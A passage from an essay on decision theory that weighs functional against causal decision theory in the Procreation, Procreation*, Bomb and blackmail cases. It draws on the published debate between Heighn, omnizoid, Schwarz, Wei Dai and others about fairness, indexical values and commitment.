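Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no *fair* problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory. They call a problem fair, informally, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds to which boxes people take, however they decide. They accept that FDT can lose in unfair problems, such as one in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT.

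Heighn, who defended FDT against omnizoid in the leg-cutting case, argues that Procreation fails this test. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* values a childless life at $1,000,000 and a life with children at $100,000. A follower of FDT is born with probability 0.99 if FDT recommends having children and 0.01 if it doesn't, so having children is worth $99,000 and staying childless $10,000. Heighn takes the birth of a CDT follower for granted, so for him staying childless is worth the full $1,000,000. Heighn concludes that the two sons face different problems and that we can't judge the theories by comparing their results.

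Part of this difference comes from counting the unborn for only one of the theories. If we count them for both, the CDT follower is also born with probability 0.99, since his father followed FDT and FDT recommends children. His expected payoff is $990,000, ten times that of the FDT follower. So in Procreation as Schwarz wrote it, CDT does better even when we include the sons who were never born. Schwarz told the 2019 commenter that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

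Heighn's complaint still holds after this correction. The father does what *FDT* recommends, so a son's behavior bears on his own birth only if he happens to follow FDT. Schwarz and another commenter worked out an everyday example with the same feature. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to return $9. She convinces him that she paid $20 instead of $10 only because she had been reading about FDT and was amused to work out that it recommends returning the $9. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because keeping $11 is better than having been paid $10. If he follows CDT, he keeps the $20. Alice was thinking about FDT, not Fred, so he would have received $20 whichever theory he followed.

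In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn offers a version called Procreation\*, in which the father followed the same decision theory as his child, so everyone faces the same problem. Heighn concludes that "FDT wins" because its followers have children and usually exist, while followers of CDT stay childless and usually don't exist.

This resembles a fix that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in a footnote. They imagine somebody who has a copy of an FDT follower and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT follower always loses this game, while followers of other theories might win. They propose comparing her results with those of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of a *CDT* follower. They say they don't know a general way to translate unfair problems like this.

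Heighn also gives a mirror-image version of Schwarz's case in which the father followed CDT, and says that followers of FDT then live happily while followers of CDT never exist. This can't be right, because a father who follows CDT usually stays childless, whichever theory his son would have followed. The few sons he has by mistake all stay childless and live happily. The table applies Heighn's numbers to all three versions, assuming that fathers do what their theory recommends 99 percent of the time.

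| Theory the father followed | FDT son, if born | CDT son, if born | FDT son, counting the unborn as $0 | CDT son, counting the unborn as $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT (Procreation) | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $99,000 | $990,000 |
| CDT (the mirror image) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The same as the son's (Procreation\*) | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $99,000 | $10,000 |

FDT comes out ahead only in Procreation\*, and only if we count the unborn.

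James proposed treating thought experiments as software tests. Each is a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a decision theory passes if it supplies the strategy with the highest score. James claimed that FDT passes every such test and that other theories don't. In Procreation, FDT fails if the program uses the strategy only for the son and keeps the father's behavior fixed, because staying childless then scores highest. If the program uses the strategy for both of them, having children scores highest and FDT passes. The test doesn't determine which program represents the problem, so we have to decide that separately.

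Schwarz similarly thinks that nobody has a criterion of fairness that doesn't already favor one of the theories. A follower of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the payoff depends on what is in box B, which she can't affect. She can't affect her father's choice in Procreation\* either, so she could make the same complaint there. We can accept Heighn's point that Schwarz's original case treats followers of the two theories differently, but it doesn't follow that Procreation\* is a neutral test.

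### Choosing an act and choosing what kind of agent to be

omnizoid denies that any of this matters to which theory is correct. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* grants that we can rig a scenario against the followers of any theory. But omnizoid holds here too that being rational doesn't always pay. Followers of FDT could do better by following CDT and enjoying a childless life.

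Heighn replies in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that following CDT was never an option, since the only question was whether to have children. That is true, but staying childless was an option, and every son who stays childless has a better life than every son who has children.

In the same post, Heighn claims that asking what kind of agent to be is the same as asking what to do in the situation at hand, because you can only do X if your decision procedure leads you to do X. So if it is wise to do X, you want to be an agent who does X. This seems right as long as we ask both questions from the same point of view. A son who asks after his birth what type of agent to be from now on will want to be one who stays childless. To want to be one who has children, he would have to ask as though his birth were still unsettled, and omnizoid sees no reason for him to do that.

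The two exchanged posts through September 2023. Heighn returned to the subject in August 2025 with *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. Confusion can't fully explain the dispute over Procreation\*, because people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what a living son should do.

### Caring about the branches in which one exists

A commenter on *Defending Functional Decision Theory* tried to locate this remaining disagreement, objecting to the claim that FDT beats CDT in Procreation\* by saying "you already exist!" You might still be uncertain how many *branches*, or alternative courses of history, you exist in. To say that FDT wins, you would have to argue that people should care about that number, which the commenter thought was arguably a matter of preference.

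In the earlier example, with r = 0.5 and b = 0.5, a son whose algorithm returns "have children" exists in 75 out of 100 branches, with a life worth 40 in each. If it returns "stay childless," he exists in 25, with a life worth 100 in each. Someone who adds up the value across branches prefers having children, by 3,000 to 2,500, while someone who cares only how good his life is in the branches where he exists prefers staying childless.

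Heighn answered that a son who exists and makes the same choice as his father must have children, since his father did. But this is certain only if their choices always match. If they match 99 percent of the time, a living son can stay childless without contradiction, and he learns that he is one of the exceptions.

A reader of omnizoid's reply suggested that FDT and CDT, as people usually describe them, involve different values. A follower of FDT acts as if she valued all copies of herself equally, while a follower of CDT acts as if she cared only about the copy she finds herself to be. The reader thought this made the argument about rationality mostly a dispute over words.

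Wei Dai called the difference in values a fair point and thought it explained why many people find updateless theories counterintuitive. But he said the dispute involves substantial issues and isn't mostly about words. He noted that an updateless agent can value some copies more than others as long as it doesn't change those values in response to what it observes. That condition rules out *indexical* values, which depend on which person one turns out to be. Dai thinks humans seem to have indexical values, and he regards what to do about them as a large open problem. He isn't satisfied with "just use CDT", because anyone who could modify herself would have an incentive to get rid of both CDT and the indexical values.

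Heighn was surprised that Dai agreed even in part, since a decision theory doesn't itself value anything. In a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, for example, each can follow FDT and stay silent while caring only about her own sentence, because she knows the other will choose as she does. The reader accepted this example but said the suggestion was about cases in which one copy makes itself *worse off* to benefit others, as with transparent boxes.

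Procreation belongs with those cases. A living son who has children gives up 60 and gets nothing in return. He can call the sacrifice worthwhile only if he gives weight to possibilities in which he wouldn't have been born.

The answer also depends on whose misery the son counts. Schwarz's son cares only about his own life, but if he identifies with the algorithm, as Nesov suggests, his father's misery is also his own. Suppose the founder of the line exists whatever the algorithm returns, and his descendants would all face the same choice. If everyone stays childless, only the founder lives, and his life is worth 100. If everyone has children, the lives of the founder and one descendant are worth 80 in total, and a second descendant raises the total to 120. An algorithm that values all its instances equally should therefore return "stay childless" if only one descendant would face the choice,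 and "have children" if two or more would.

### Three measures of success

Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face those problems. By this measure, he says, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT, including in Procreation, where they take the best option still open to them once they are born. He grants that people who stay silent fare better in the twin prisoners case. Two followers of CDT both confess and serve five years each, while two followers of FDT stay silent and serve one year each. He told the 2019 commenter that he couldn't prove this was the right test.

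We could instead judge a decision rule by how well an agent who follows it does over a whole lifetime. Schwarz describes this as asking which rule an engineer should build into an agent who will meet predictors and blackmailers. An agent known to refuse blackmail receives fewer threats, and Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT. But an engineer who is building only the son can't change what the father did, so she would make the son follow CDT. She would have reason to choose FDT only if the same design also went into the father. As Schwarz points out, an agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if *FDT in general* gave a different recommendation, and not just the effects of her own dispositions.

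In William MacAskill's Bomb example, the first two measures disagree even though nobody's birth is in question. An agent must take one of two boxes, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one, and she makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent sees a bomb in the left box. FDT recommends taking that box and burning to death. Heighn defends this by arguing that people who would take the left box save $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. An engineer building agents for this problem would want them to take the left box if she valued each life at $1,000,000, as Heighn does in the example. But taking the left box is a disastrous choice when judged by the decision the unlucky agent actually faces.

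Everyone in the Bomb example exists whatever the predictor expects, so we can compare whole lives without counting anyone who was never born. In Procreation\*, CDT does better, $1,000,000 to $100,000, if we count only lives that have actually begun. FDT does better only on a third measure, which also counts lives that never begin and values them at zero. A person could therefore accept FDT's answers about blackmail because they make lives go better, and still reject its answer in Procreation\*.

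Schwarz adds that an engineer could also get the benefits of FDT by changing what agents want. For example, a vengeful follower of CDT won't pay a blackmailer. Similarly, if fathers and sons enjoyed having children, c would disappear and the line would continue without anyone following FDT. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* compares this to improving a chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The comparison is fair if the question is what Schwarz's son should do, since his misery is part of the problem. It is less fair as an objection to the engineer, who can choose the agents' desires as well as their decision theory and only wants them to do well.

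### FDT as a theory of commitment

omnizoid allows that FDT may be a fine account of what type of agent to be, and a commenter on the debate argued that it shouldn't count as a decision theory at all. This suggests a compromise. CDT or EDT would determine which act is rational, and FDT would describe the commitments that people should make and then keep, even when breaking them would be better for them. We could then agree with Schwarz that paying a blackmailer is the rational act, and still advise people to become the kind of person who doesn't pay.

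Ordinary habits fit this reading well. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who values being fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. Each session seems worth skipping when considered alone. But if she will make the same decision next week as she makes today, she should go. A reader of omnizoid's reply likewise thought that people deciding whether to exercise should ask what kind of person they want to be. The reader admitted that CDT can reach the same answer, because skipping today makes skipping tomorrow more likely.

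Procreation fits much less well. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following CDT would modify herself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in those already under way. The son's dilemma began before he was born. If he commits himself today, he may deter blackmailers he hasn't met yet, but his father has already chosen. He would lose 60 and gain nothing by extending the commitment to cover his father's choice.

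The son could still commit to always doing whatever it would have been best to be committed to from the beginning, which would require him to have children. The best reason to make such a broad commitment is that people may be unable to commit more selectively. Someone who allows herself exceptions might keep finding more of them, and blackmailers might notice. If so, the son should weigh what he expects to save by deterring blackmailers against the misery of having children. This is an ordinary calculation about the effects of a commitment, and it doesn't rely on his father's decision theory.

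One reader suggested that omnizoid replace Procreation with Parfit's hitchhiker after he has reached the city, because Heighn couldn't call that case unfair. omnizoid agreed that the same argument applies, but pointed out that the hitchhiker had an earlier chance to try to be rational, and the commitment reading depends on such a chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't accept the compromise in any case, since they think it is rational to act as you would have committed yourself to act. The hitchhiker who pays in the city does what he had a chance to promise in the desert. But the son would have had to make his promise before his father decided whether to have him, so their principle applies to him only if it covers commitments that nobody could ever have made.
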